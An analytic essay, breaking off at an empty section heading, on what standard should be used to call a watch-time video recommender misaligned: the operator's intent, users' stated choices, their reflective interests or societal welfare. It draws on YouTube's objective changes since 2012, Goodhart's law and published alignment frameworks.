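# By Whose Standard Is a Watch-Time Recommender Misaligned? Operator Intent, Users' Choices, Users' Reflective Interests and Societal Welfare

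## The watch-time recommender and the four benchmarks

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks and orders the items each user of a service sees. Social networks, news sites, online shops and streaming services all use recommenders. Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that a recommender often works without a search query, so the user opens the app and finds a selection already there. On a video service, it fills the home page and the queue of what plays next. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that recommendations account for more of the site's viewing than channel subscriptions or searches do.

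The company that builds and runs a recommender, its operator, has to give it a quantity to maximise. For video, an obvious choice is watch time, the total minutes users spend watching. A recommender that maximises watch time meets its specification, yet many people call it misaligned, AI researchers' term for systems whose behaviour does not fit the goals or values of the people they ought to serve. The complaint makes sense only against some standard other than the specification, and there are at least four candidates: what the operator intends, what users say they choose, what users would want on reflection, and what is good for society.

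### How a video recommender works

YouTube holds billions of videos, far too many to score in the moment after a user opens the app, so engineers split the work into stages. Candidate generation narrows the catalogue to a few hundred videos that might suit the user. A ranking model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate and turns that prediction into a score, and the app shows the highest-scoring videos in order. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described this design. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer YouTube system that still has this outline, with candidate generation, pre-ranking and ranking. The candidate generator added in that system is a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) retrained on watch histories.

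The predictions come from records of past behaviour. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most large platforms' models work in roughly the same way, predicting a user's response to an item from how similar users responded to similar items. Users count as similar mainly because they watched the same things. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates more than half a million data points, if videos average 20 seconds and the user skips half of them.

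In a watch-time recommender, the predicted response is the number of minutes watched. A video the user ignores scores zero, and one the user clicks and leaves after a minute scores one. Expected watch time therefore combines the chance of a click with the length of the viewing that follows. A video with a 10% chance of a click that would then hold the user for 8 minutes has an expected watch time of 0.8 minutes. A video with a 4% chance that would hold them for 25 minutes has an expected watch time of 1.0 minutes, so it ranks higher. He et al. report a similar trade-off for long videos in a real system. Their model's recommendations had 1.42 times the click rate of the existing system's but only 0.72 times the watch time per view. If every click counts as one view, the minutes watched per video shown hardly changed, at about 1.02 times the existing system's.

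The 2016 system estimated this quantity by modifying logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression counts every click once and learns the odds of a click. Covington and colleagues instead weighted each click by the minutes watched after it, according to Adrian Colyer's blog summary of the paper (2016). When clicks are rare, the resulting odds are close to the expected minutes watched per video shown. The paper describes the ranking objective as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression", as quoted by the trade site Tubefilter (2017). An impression is one showing of one video to one user.

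What users do next goes back into the records, and the next version of the model trains on it. The model in *PLUM* takes in roughly 250 million examples a day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the only way to learn how somebody responds to a video is to show it to them. Engineers mostly have to train a new ranking rule on records that an older rule produced. One common correction weights each record by the new rule's probability of showing that video divided by the old rule's, so that choices the new rule would make more often count for more.

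### The objective as a formula

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, supplies a compact way to write all this down. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) states the task as choosing the policy with the highest expected return over a whole sequence of interactions. With minutes as the reward, and without the usual discount on later rewards, the specified objective becomes

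$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{u\in U}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T_u} m(x_{u,t},\,a_{u,t})\right]$$

- $\pi$ is a policy: a rule that takes the data on a user at a given moment and returns the videos to show. $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy by this objective.
- $U$ is the set of users, and $T_u$ is the number of occasions on which user $u$ receives recommendations during the period that counts.
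- $x_{u,t}$ is the state, meaning the data on user $u$ at occasion $t$ (watch history, time of day, device).
- $a_{u,t}$ is the action, meaning the videos that the policy shows on that occasion.
- $m(x_{u,t},a_{u,t})$ is the number of minutes the user then watches.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the expected value, an average over everything uncertain in how users will respond if policy $\pi$ is in charge.
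- $\arg\max_{\pi}$ picks out the policy for which the quantity in brackets is largest.

The sum covers the whole period, so maximizing it is harder than ranking videos by their own minutes. $T_u$ depends on the policy, so a video that brings the user back tomorrow is also credited with tomorrow's viewing. Later states $x_{u,t}$ also depend on earlier actions, because what people have watched affects what they will watch.

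YouTube moved some way towards this fuller objective in 2019. According to the *Survey*, the system's state was a numerical summary of the user's watch history, its action was one video from a catalogue of about a million, and the engineers judged success by the time users spent watching. But the learned policy was one of many candidate generators and did not run the whole recommender.

The pure watch-time maximiser is thus a simplified case, and large platforms say that they now combine many signals. YouTube has changed its objective more than once. In his post, Goodrow lists clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes, and concedes that "not all watchtime is equal". According to a YouTube help page, the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Alissa Cooper and Zander Arnao, who study platform policy at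 Georgetown University, say that TikTok aims for time spent in the app and continued use. These statements are hard for outsiders to check because the companies do not publish the weight of each signal, and Narayanan still gives expected watch time as YouTube's primary objective. The simplified case is still useful because it holds the objective fixed, so two people who disagree about the recommender must be disagreeing about the standard.

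### Two gaps

A watch-time recommender can go wrong in two ways. It may fail to meet its objective, as when the model mispredicts what a user will watch, recommends a page of dull videos, and doesn't get the expected watch time. Or its objective may differ from the benchmark by which somebody judges it, so that it achieves the planned watch time but watch time was the wrong target by that benchmark.

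Suppose now that the recommender fully achieves its objective. No real system comes close. According to Narayanan, users engage with (click, like, share and so on) under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Suppose also that watch time is measured accurately, so that the log counts only minutes somebody watched and excludes, for example, a phone playing to an empty room. These assumptions remove any gap between the recommender's behaviour and its objective, so any remaining problem must lie between the objective and the benchmark.

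An operator would choose an objective that leaves such a gap mostly because the alternatives give no guidance on individual recommendations. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about contented users who come back for years, but neither goal determines which of 300 candidate videos to show one person first. Watch time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, and it provides feedback on every video within minutes of showing it.

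Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose that, among ordinary videos, the ones people watch longest are generally the ones they value most. A system that searches billions of videos for the highest watch times will find the exceptions, which hold people's attention for reasons unrelated to how much they value them.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which pushing further damages it. Which form applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large mismatches occur. When they are common enough, the damage has no limit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose a designer cares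 about $L$ attributes of the world but the objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. Under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising this objective eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large amount. In the case of video, the objective includes minutes watched but not sleep, and the two compete for the same limited hours.

These theorems are about models, and whether watch time has the long-tailed discrepancy or meets the conditions is an empirical question. Mathematics also can't determine which goal watch time should be compared with, and the discrepancy can't be measured until someone names that goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the phrase "proxy gaming" for systems that score well on a proxy while missing the ideal goal, and gives the feeds of YouTube and Facebook as examples. Whether watch time misses the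 ideal goal depends on whose goal is meant, since it could be a good proxy for advertising revenue and a poor one for the viewer's well-being.

### The four benchmarks

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) defines the recommender alignment problem as fitting recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. This definition leaves open whether a recommender is aligned when those goals conflict. Considering each benchmark separately shows where they do.

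Operator intent is what the operator wants the recommender to achieve, which may differ from the objective it wrote down. An operator might choose watch time as the objective because it wants a loyal audience. The recommender falls short of this benchmark if maximizing watch time prevents the operator from building one.

Stated choice is what users say they want, through ratings, surveys, settings or buttons such as "not interested". It contrasts with revealed preference, which is inferred from what they do. A recommender falls short of this benchmark if it keeps showing users videos they have asked not to see, no matter how long they watch them.

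Reflective interest is what a user would want for themselves if they were informed, unhurried and in control of their impulses. By this standard, a recommender can fail a user who has never complained or changed a setting, if that user would have wanted something else after thinking clearly about their own viewing.

Societal welfare is the good of everyone affected, including people who never open the app. It includes externalities, which are the harms and benefits that fall on people who had no part in the choice that caused them. A recommender could therefore satisfy its operator and all its users and still fall short of this benchmark.

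### Gabriel's list

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things to which an AI system might align. His is the best-known list of this kind.

| Target | Gabriel's definition, in short | Place in the watch-time case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system does what a person tells it to do | The specified objective, met by assumption |
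| Expressed intentions | It does what the person means it to do | Operator intent |
| Revealed preferences | It does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | None of the four; watch time is itself a record of behaviour |
| Informed preferences | It does what the person would want if rational and informed | Reflective interest |
| Interests or well-being | It does what is objectively best for the person | Close to reflective interest, but independent of what the person would want |
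| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Societal welfare, as one candidate |

The fit is imperfect, mainly because Gabriel concentrates on cases with one person and one machine. In those cases, the person who gives the instruction is also the one whose preferences and interests are at stake, and each step down the list moves further from that person's literal words. With a recommender, though, the operator writes the instruction, the user does the watching, and some of the effects reach third parties. Gabriel and Ghazavi remarked in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explicitly raises the question of whose preferences, goals or well-being should count.

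Stated choice has no row of its own, but it is closest to expressed intentions, provided that the intentions are the user's. Gabriel's revealed preferences rest on behaviour as opposed to expressed opinion, though a tap on "not interested" is arguably both. Gabriel would argue that behaviour doesn't settle what a user wants, because many different sets of preferences make the same behaviour optimal. Three hours of viewing could reflect delight, habit or having nothing better to do. A watch-time maximiser may therefore fail to satisfy revealed preferences, even though it might seem to satisfy them almost by construction.

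The last row covers more than societal welfare. For Gabriel, values can include justice, rights and the natural environment. The aggregate interest of everyone, with priority for the worst-off, is only one of his example principles. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. The objection is fair, but the wider literature is even less precise. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, found researchers using values, goals and preferences interchangeably as alignment targets. With a recommender, that habit would confuse a judgement about what a company wanted with one about what its viewers wanted.

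## Operator intent as the benchmark

The operator chose the objective, so an obvious benchmark is what the operator hoped to get from it. Much alignment research uses "aligned" in roughly this sense. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with its operator, whom he calls H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, quote this definition and take it to be mainly about the operator. They point out that a system trying to do what its operator wants would be aligned by this definition even if the operator wanted something that greatly harmed other people.

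Christiano's definition concerns motives, not results. In his example, an assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned, because he was trying to get what the employer wanted and was only wrong about what that was. The watch-time recommender only ranks videos by expected minutes. It has no estimate of what the company wants and doesn't try to find out. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano called a system misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want it to do. Applied strictly, that wording might make the recommender misaligned even if its operator wanted only minutes, which would be an odd verdict. But Christiano has also warned that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system, so it would be unfair to press this point too far.

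Korinek and Balwit avoid the difficulty with their own term, direct alignment, which compares goals. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whether or not it imposes externalities on anyone else. Their companion term, social alignment, takes into account everyone affected. They say a system has a goal whenever that is a useful way to describe it, so applying their definition to a ranking model doesn't require deciding whether the model has motives. They treat the operator as a single party, although they note that different parties could create, run and control a system.

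### The case for judging by the operator's goals

This benchmark separates engineering failures from conflicts of interest, which need different remedies. Suppose a video service wants subscribers who stay for years, but its recommender fills the home page with misleading titles that drive them away. The company is losing by this, so its engineers have good reason to fix the problem once they understand it. Now suppose the company earns more from the misleading titles and knows it. Better engineering would make things worse for users, because a more accurate model would find more such titles. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that direct alignment mostly calls for more robust implementation, while social alignment calls for governance because it typically fails where one party's goals conflict with the group's. Calling both companies' recommenders misaligned, without distinguishing the two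 cases, leaves it unclear whether the remedy is engineering or regulation.

Operator intent also leaves evidence, because companies write down targets, decide which experiments count as successes and reward staff accordingly. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that YouTube used its internal metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff and built its recommender. An investigator with access to such records can compare them with the objective in the code. Nobody has a comparable record of what a billion users would want on reflection. But company records are hard to get, since most stay internal until a court or a leak makes them public.

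The operator-intent standard also makes it clearer who is to blame for harm. If a recommender does exactly what its company wants and people suffer for it, the recommender is aligned by this standard, and the complaint goes to the people who run it. Calling the recommender misaligned suggests a technical fault, which gives the company's managers an excuse for a choice the company made.

### Three steps at which delegation can fail

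Korinek and Balwit analyse direct alignment as a problem of delegation. They borrow their terms from economics, where a principal hands over a task and an agent carries it out. Economists usually assume that the two have different goals and look for incentives that will make the agent act as the principal wants. The principal of an AI system has more power than an employer because she can choose the agent's goals, so the difficulty is in choosing those goals well and conveying them accurately to the system. Three steps lead from the actions the principal wants to the actions the system takes.

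1. **Identifying the goal.** The principal works out which goals correspond to the outcomes she wants. Korinek and Balwit stress scope here. People weigh many subgoals against one another, often without noticing, and a system that receives only one of them may pursue it at the expense of the rest. A video company that thinks only of viewing may forget that it also cares about its reputation.
2. **Conveying the goal.** The principal puts the goal into a form the machine can use. In one of their examples, a man on his way to a party tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. He means his brother, whose entry in the contact list is "Jonathan", and the phone wakes his boss. A video company does something similar if it wants an audience that enjoys the service and writes down "minutes".
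3. **Turning the goal into action.** The system has the goal and acts on it badly, perhaps because of bugs or poor training data. Korinek and Balwit's example is a developer who wants hiring software without racial bias and removes race from its data. The software picks up names and addresses that correlate with race, and its decisions are biased anyway.

The recommender in the simplified case fully achieves its objective, which rules out a failure at the last step. If it falls short of operator intent, the company either misjudged its own goals or wrote them down badly. Korinek and Balwit concede that the steps cannot be cleanly separated in practice, as recommenders show. A company that maximises clicks may have decided that it wants clicks, or it may want contented viewers and use clicks as a proxy. The difference affects how easily anyone can check the recommender against operator intent.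 When a company has misjudged its own goals, its written targets contain the same mistake as its code, so an investigator who compares the two will not find it.

### Two versions of Mark

Korinek and Balwit give two versions of an example in which a man called Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network. In one version, he learns that the system sharply increases political polarisation, but he does not change course. They class this as a failure of social alignment, since the system achieved its assigned goal and imposed large externalities on society. In the other, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. They class this as a failure of direct alignment, because he specified too narrow a goal and did not foresee the side effect.

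The software and the polarisation can be identical in the two cases, but Mark wants different things. The dismayed Mark wanted something like engagement without polarisation, and he left the part about polarisation out of the objective. The other Mark either did not mind polarisation or minded it less than he valued engagement, so he left out nothing that would have changed his decision. Direct alignment is a relation between a system and its operator, so a change in either can alter it, and a system can become misaligned because its operator's goals have changed.

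Using operator intent as the benchmark has uncomfortable consequences. The more an operator cares about, the more ways its system can be misaligned, and if an operator cares only about minutes watched, its watch-time recommender is aligned as long as the software works. A company could even remove a misalignment by ceasing to care about the goal its system fails to serve. A defender of the benchmark can reply that "aligned" doesn't imply approval. The indifferent Mark has an aligned system but deserves much more blame than the dismayed Mark, and the benchmark makes this clear. I think this reply succeeds logically, though it requires readers not to hear approval in the word.

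The benchmark also relies heavily on evidence of the operator's state of mind, and an operator can easily express dismay without feeling it. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told a conference in 2017 that one can't always understand the downstream effects of a technology and that part of the answer is a willingness to change, according to Tubefilter's *Susan Wojcicki On YouTube’s Social Responsibility, What She Asks In Job Interviews* (2017). Either the dismayed Mark or the indifferent one could say the same. An operator's later actions are better evidence. If the dismayed Mark is still running the same model two years later, and could have changed it, he has probably weighed the polarisation and accepted it.

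### YouTube's changes of objective

YouTube changed course more than once. When Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put views above everything else and its models maximised clicks, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. View counts rose sharply. When the engineers looked at what users were doing, they found that the system also counted a view when someone clicked on a video they didn't want. For example, a user looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about it, and leave to try another video.

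Goodrow proposed watch time in an email to YouTube's leaders in September 2011 and won the argument six months later. This chronology comes from *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a commentator's summary of the story in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. The change took effect on 15 March 2012, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Creators who had made a living from misleading videos called to complain.

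Sources disagree about whether total viewing time rose or fell. YouTube reported an immediate increase in time spent watching across the site, in a blog post that Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates to August 2012. Softpedia, a technology news site, reported that total time had fallen along with views, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. With that rise, a 20% fall in views would leave total time about 7% lower. But Softpedia dated the fall in views from January, before Goodrow's change, and seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views. YouTube had the logs, so its account is more likely to be right, though it had a reason to present the change as a success.

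YouTube then made watch time its main target. Efrati reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that in the autumn of 2012 its chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, ten times the existing level and about 20% of the time people spent watching television. YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. In *You know what’s cool?*, Goodrow (2017) presented the billion hours as a measure of people's enjoyment.

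By then the objective was changing again. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that YouTube had altered the recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Arab News reported in late 2017 that since January the system had been using predictions from a large user survey. Jim McFadden, an engineer on the recommender, had worried that too many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and make-up tutorials were a waste. By 2019 YouTube had two more internal metrics, total time on the site (including time spent on comments) and "quality watch time", which it had not finished defining.

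### Did the earlier objectives miss the operator's intent?

A new objective doesn't prove that the old one was misaligned with the operator. The company may have wanted the same thing all along and discovered that the old objective didn't capture it. But it may also have started to want something else, or its circumstances may have changed so that the old objective no longer served its purposes.

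YouTube seems to have dropped clicks mostly because it discovered that using them was a mistake. Goodrow told Business Insider that a long string of clicks had turned out to be a poor estimate of the value viewers were getting, and YouTube accepted a large fall in its best-known statistic to correct this. But persuading the leadership took six months and countless meetings, so some of the people in those meetings presumably did want views. In its August 2012 post, YouTube also stated an ambition that clicks could never have served. It noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day and that it had a lot of growing to do to become the most important medium in people's lives. A company that had just decided to compete with television would have dropped clicks even if they had suited its earlier aims perfectly.

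Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two published accounts of the 2012 change. In one, the aim was quality for users, because clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas watch time was a better sign that people found a video worth finishing. In the other, the aim was revenue, because longer sessions produce more advertising, which a click rate per video does not capture. Gamba and colleagues add that both can be true. YouTube itself gave both reasons in 2012, citing happier viewers and more revenue for its partners, and Goodrow told Business Insider that the change would be better for users and for advertising.

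The click-maximising recommender missed what YouTube wanted on either account, but the choice between the accounts matters much more for the watch-time recommender that replaced it. Suppose a user stays up until two in the morning watching videos and regrets it the next day. The recommender did its job if YouTube wanted advertising revenue, but failed if YouTube wanted its viewers to get value from their time. In his 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. He said YouTube did not want viewers to regret the time they spent, so it had to do more to measure value.

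This is evidence that watch time had missed the operator's intent, but it is weaker than the evidence about clicks. Arab News reported that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximise viewing time even after it introduced the surveys, so the surveys may have been a better way to do that. Advertisers also began a series of boycotts in March 2017, and the metrics that Bergen and Shaw described were supposed to favour videos more acceptable to advertisers and the public. A company that had wanted profit throughout would have had good reason to make those changes. But the boycotts can't explain the surveys, which entered the recommender two months earlier. McFadden's worry about wasted evenings explains them better, and it suggests that at least some of the people who built the system had always wanted it to do more than increase viewing time.

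### Does a far-sighted operator want what its users want?

The quality and revenue accounts might agree in the long run. Users who regret the time they spend watching will eventually leave, and the operator will lose the advertising revenue they bring in, so an operator that plans far enough ahead has a financial reason to prevent regret. If this is right, operator intent and users' interests largely coincide, and a watch-time recommender that users regret using is misaligned by both standards.

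A small model shows what the argument needs. Suppose a user watches $m$ minutes a day and has a fixed chance $q$ each day of leaving for good. The user stays for $1/q$ days on average, so the expected total is

$$V=\frac{m}{q}$$

With 60 minutes a day and a 0.2% daily chance of leaving, $V$ is 30,000 minutes. Suppose the operator removes the videos people regret, viewing falls to 50 minutes a day, and the chance of leaving falls to 0.15%. $V$ rises to about 33,300 minutes, so the operator gains. Giving up minutes raises $V$ only if the chance of leaving falls by a larger percentage than the minutes do. Regret that never makes anyone leave has no effect on $q$, and an operator that cares only about $V$ would lose by acting on it.

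The specified objective already includes this trade-off. It is total watch time over the whole period, so a recommender that fully achieves it will not show any video that loses more future viewing than it gains today. Taking a longer view can therefore correct a crude system that counts only today's minutes, but it cannot answer complaints about the ideal watch-time maximiser, because any videos that users still regret there are ones that increase total watch time.

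It takes long experiments to find out how much regret makes people leave. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines the public evidence with the views of 18 workshop participants, including representatives of seven large platforms. It defines retention as users' active choice to use a platform, which companies measure by daily or monthly active users or by sessions.

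The platforms' evidence mainly shows that their usual feeds increase engagement. Platforms reported that users with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it, and that these effects lasted for months or years. In 2020 experiments, roughly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The usual feeds in such comparisons used many signals besides predicted engagement, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicted engagement. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't show that users are getting what they want.

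Two other experiments bear more directly on the argument, because in each of them a platform compared more engagement now with higher quality.

- Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula. The biggest change was the loss of the terms that counted against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and they saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.
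- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. In his 2021 post Goodrow put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months.

Both results favour the far-sighted operator, but they also show how easily a company could miss the long-term benefit. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. At that stage, Facebook's quality terms and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos would probably have looked like mistakes. Longer experiments take more resources, and a platform can test only a few of the possible ranking formulas with them. Analysing records of ordinary use takes fewer resources, but users who see different content also differ in other ways that bias the estimates.

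The rest of the evidence is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. They also credit YouTube's 2012 change with a long-term increase in retention, but the Goodrow post they cite gives no retention figure. Business Insider reported only that as many people were visiting the site as before.

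The argument holds for some content, since clickbait and tabloid videos can hurt a platform on balance, although the published effects are small. These are easy cases because people often dislike such material as soon as they have clicked on it. Neither experiment tested videos that users enjoy while watching but regret later, where a watch-time recommender's rankings are most likely to differ from its users' own judgments.

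There is also a problem with how companies measure long-term value. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google describe how recommender designers turned from clicks to "long-term value". In practice, they write, designers mostly measure this value by retention or sustained engagement, which they treat as proxies for satisfaction. They object that such metrics often fail to address addiction and other long-term risks to well-being, and may make these risks worse. If two people open the app every day for a year, their retention is identical even if one looks forward to it and the other keeps trying to stop. A company that treats retention as proof of satisfaction will always conclude that keeping users serves them, because it has no measurement that could show otherwise.

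An operator can be patient without caring about its users. Korinek and Balwit note that direct alignment takes account of effects on other people only as far as the operator is altruistic. A patient but selfish operator counts users' regret only when it predicts that they will leave. An operator that cares about its users counts their regret regardless, and only that operator would treat a user who keeps trying to stop watching as a sign that the recommender has failed.

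### A company with several intents

Mark is one man who presumably knows what he wants, but a company's managers, engineers, salespeople and owners may want different things from the same recommender. Even the company's formal goals have several levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things people can mean when they say a platform maximises something.

| Level | What it guides | Typical measures |
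|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | The goals of a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, quality |
| Holdback objective | Team goals over 6 to 12 months, judged against users who did not get the new features | Changes in posts or videos seen, daily active users and quality |
| Launch objective | The decision to release a feature, usually after a test of 1 to 2 weeks | Changes in clicks, posts or videos seen, and quality |
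| Value function objective | The ranking of individual items | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

A recommender can match the operator's intent at one level and miss it at another. If the ranking formula and the launch tests both measure minutes watched, but the company's topline goal is daily active users, the recommender may pass every test its engineers set and still fall short of that goal.

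One way to settle whose intent counts is to use the goal that the company's leaders officially adopted. This is easy to check, but YouTube's official goal between 2012 and 2016 was a billion hours of watch time a day, so a recommender that maximised watch time was aligned nearly by definition. Under this standard, McFadden's worry about wasted evenings would not count, and neither would the complaints of critics inside the company who, according to Bergen and Shaw, said that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

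One could also judge the recommender by the profits its owners presumably want, instead of by the official goal. The verdict then depends on the advertising market, so the same recommender could have been aligned in 2016 and misaligned after the boycotts of 2017. Another option is to infer the company's intent from its conduct, but Gabriel's point that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour applies to companies as well as users. The quality and revenue accounts of 2012, for example, both explain the same conduct.

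An operator may sometimes have no single intent. Korinek and Balwit recall Condorcet's eighteenth-century discovery that majority votes can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. This can happen in a management team as easily as in an electorate, for example when three executives rank three objectives.

- The first prefers clicks to watch time and watch time to satisfaction.
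- The second prefers watch time to satisfaction and satisfaction to clicks.
- The third prefers satisfaction to clicks and clicks to watch time.

Clicks then beat watch time by two votes to one, watch time beats satisfaction, and satisfaction beats clicks, so whichever objective the company adopts, a majority of its executives would prefer a different one.

Korinek and Balwit propose holding a system to society's preferences only where people broadly agree, and they allow that a corporation's stakeholders can form a small society of their own. Under that standard, a recommender that maximized clicks was clearly misaligned with YouTube's intent. By March 2012 the company's leaders agreed that they did not want clicks on misleading thumbnails, and they agreed strongly enough to give up a fifth of their daily views. They never reached a comparable agreement about viewers who stay up too late.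 Seven years later, the company was measuring "quality watch time" without having settled what quality meant. Because YouTube had not yet decided what it wanted for those viewers, its recommender could hardly be called misaligned with the company's intent on that point.

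## Users' stated choices as the benchmark

If a company has not decided what it wants for its viewers, the viewers could decide instead, and the obvious way to learn what they want is to ask them. Defenders of watch time reply that asking is unnecessary because people show what they want by what they watch.

### Watching as choosing

The revealed-preference argument, that people's choices show what they value, is a good one. Someone who picks one of twenty videos on a home page and watches it for 25 minutes has given up time that she could have spent on anything else. In a survey, she can claim to love documentaries without ever sitting through one. Behavioural data also covers every video she sees, while few people fill in surveys, and using it leaves a company less room to decide for her what she ought to like. Goodrow's 2021 post for YouTube applies the argument to a tennis fan who watches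 20 minutes of Wimbledon highlights and a few seconds of match analysis. Goodrow thinks it safe to assume that the fan found the highlights more valuable.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes engagement-based ranking as treating engagement with an item as a sign that the user wants to see it. Some evidence supports this reading. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological timeline for a long period, and *Bonsai* (2025) reports that in November 2021 they received about 38% fewer impressions per day. People who disliked the ranked timeline would presumably have used it less. Milli, Carroll and colleagues also recall that critics once blamed YouTube's recommender for leading viewers to extreme political videos. Later studies found that viewers often reached such channels through subscriptions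 and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were looking for this content.

But inferring that a user wanted a video because she watched it requires three assumptions. The first is that she knew her options. A recommender shows her a page of videos picked from billions, so her choice shows at most that she preferred this video to the others on the page and to closing the app. If the title misled her, it doesn't show even that. The second assumption is that she wasn't giving in to temptation, which economists model as a problem of self-control. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) lists addictive videos and posts that people answer out of anger among the things people engage with but don't value. The third assumption is that she had a real alternative. Leaving YouTube means giving up the channels that publish only there, and no rival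 offers the same catalogue with a different ranking.

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the revealed-preference argument supports using people's choices as the benchmark, not their watch time. Suppose 9% of the people who see a 3-minute video on mending a tap click on it and watch it through, while 2% do the same with a 20-minute video on the same repair. The expected watch times are 0.27 and 0.40 minutes per person shown each video. A watch-time maximiser ranks the long video higher, although users choose the short one more than four times as often, so revealed preference would count against the recommender here.

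### The case for asking

Asking users what they want respects their authority over their own feeds. Someone who asks not to see videos about dieting doesn't have to show that they harm her or explain why she watched three of them last week. Her request settles what she wants from the service, even if her viewing history suggests otherwise.

Stated choices are also easier to observe than a company's intentions or a user's considered wishes, because a rating or button press leaves a dated record. YouTube, for example, says viewers can remove recommendations that don't interest them, delete videos from their history, choose topics and answer surveys.

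Without controls they trust, people start choosing what to watch in order to influence what the recommender infers about them. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (Smith, Jayne and Burke, 2022) describes LGBTQIA+ users of TikTok who were careful about which videos they finished, because they feared that finishing the wrong one would lead TikTok to mislabel them. Their watch time therefore no longer shows what they would enjoy watching. Controls that worked would let these users state their wishes directly and watch whatever they liked, which would also make their watch time better evidence of what they enjoy.

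### Stars and valued watch time

YouTube's surveys ask viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. Viewers who give one or two stars are asked about the low rating, and those who give four or five are asked what they liked, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

Most viewings have no rating, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it receives and uses it to predict how everyone else would have answered. The engineers keep some of the real answers out of the training data and check the model's predictions against them.

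YouTube doesn't publish the formula that turns these predictions into rankings, but a simple version would multiply expected watch time by the predicted chance of a high rating. For example, ranking by watch time alone would put a video with an expected watch time of 0.8 minutes below one with 1.0 minutes. If 90% of the first video's viewers would give it four or five stars and only 60% of the second's would, their expected valued watch times are 0.72 and 0.60 minutes, and the first video ranks higher.

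This brings the objective closer to what users say, but it still measures time, so a five-star video of 2 minutes counts a tenth as much as a four-star video of 20 minutes. The engineers also check the model against survey answers they held back, which leaves out viewers who ignore surveys. If those viewers have different tastes, the model could pass the check and still be wrong about most of the audience.

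### Interpreting behaviour through one explicit signal

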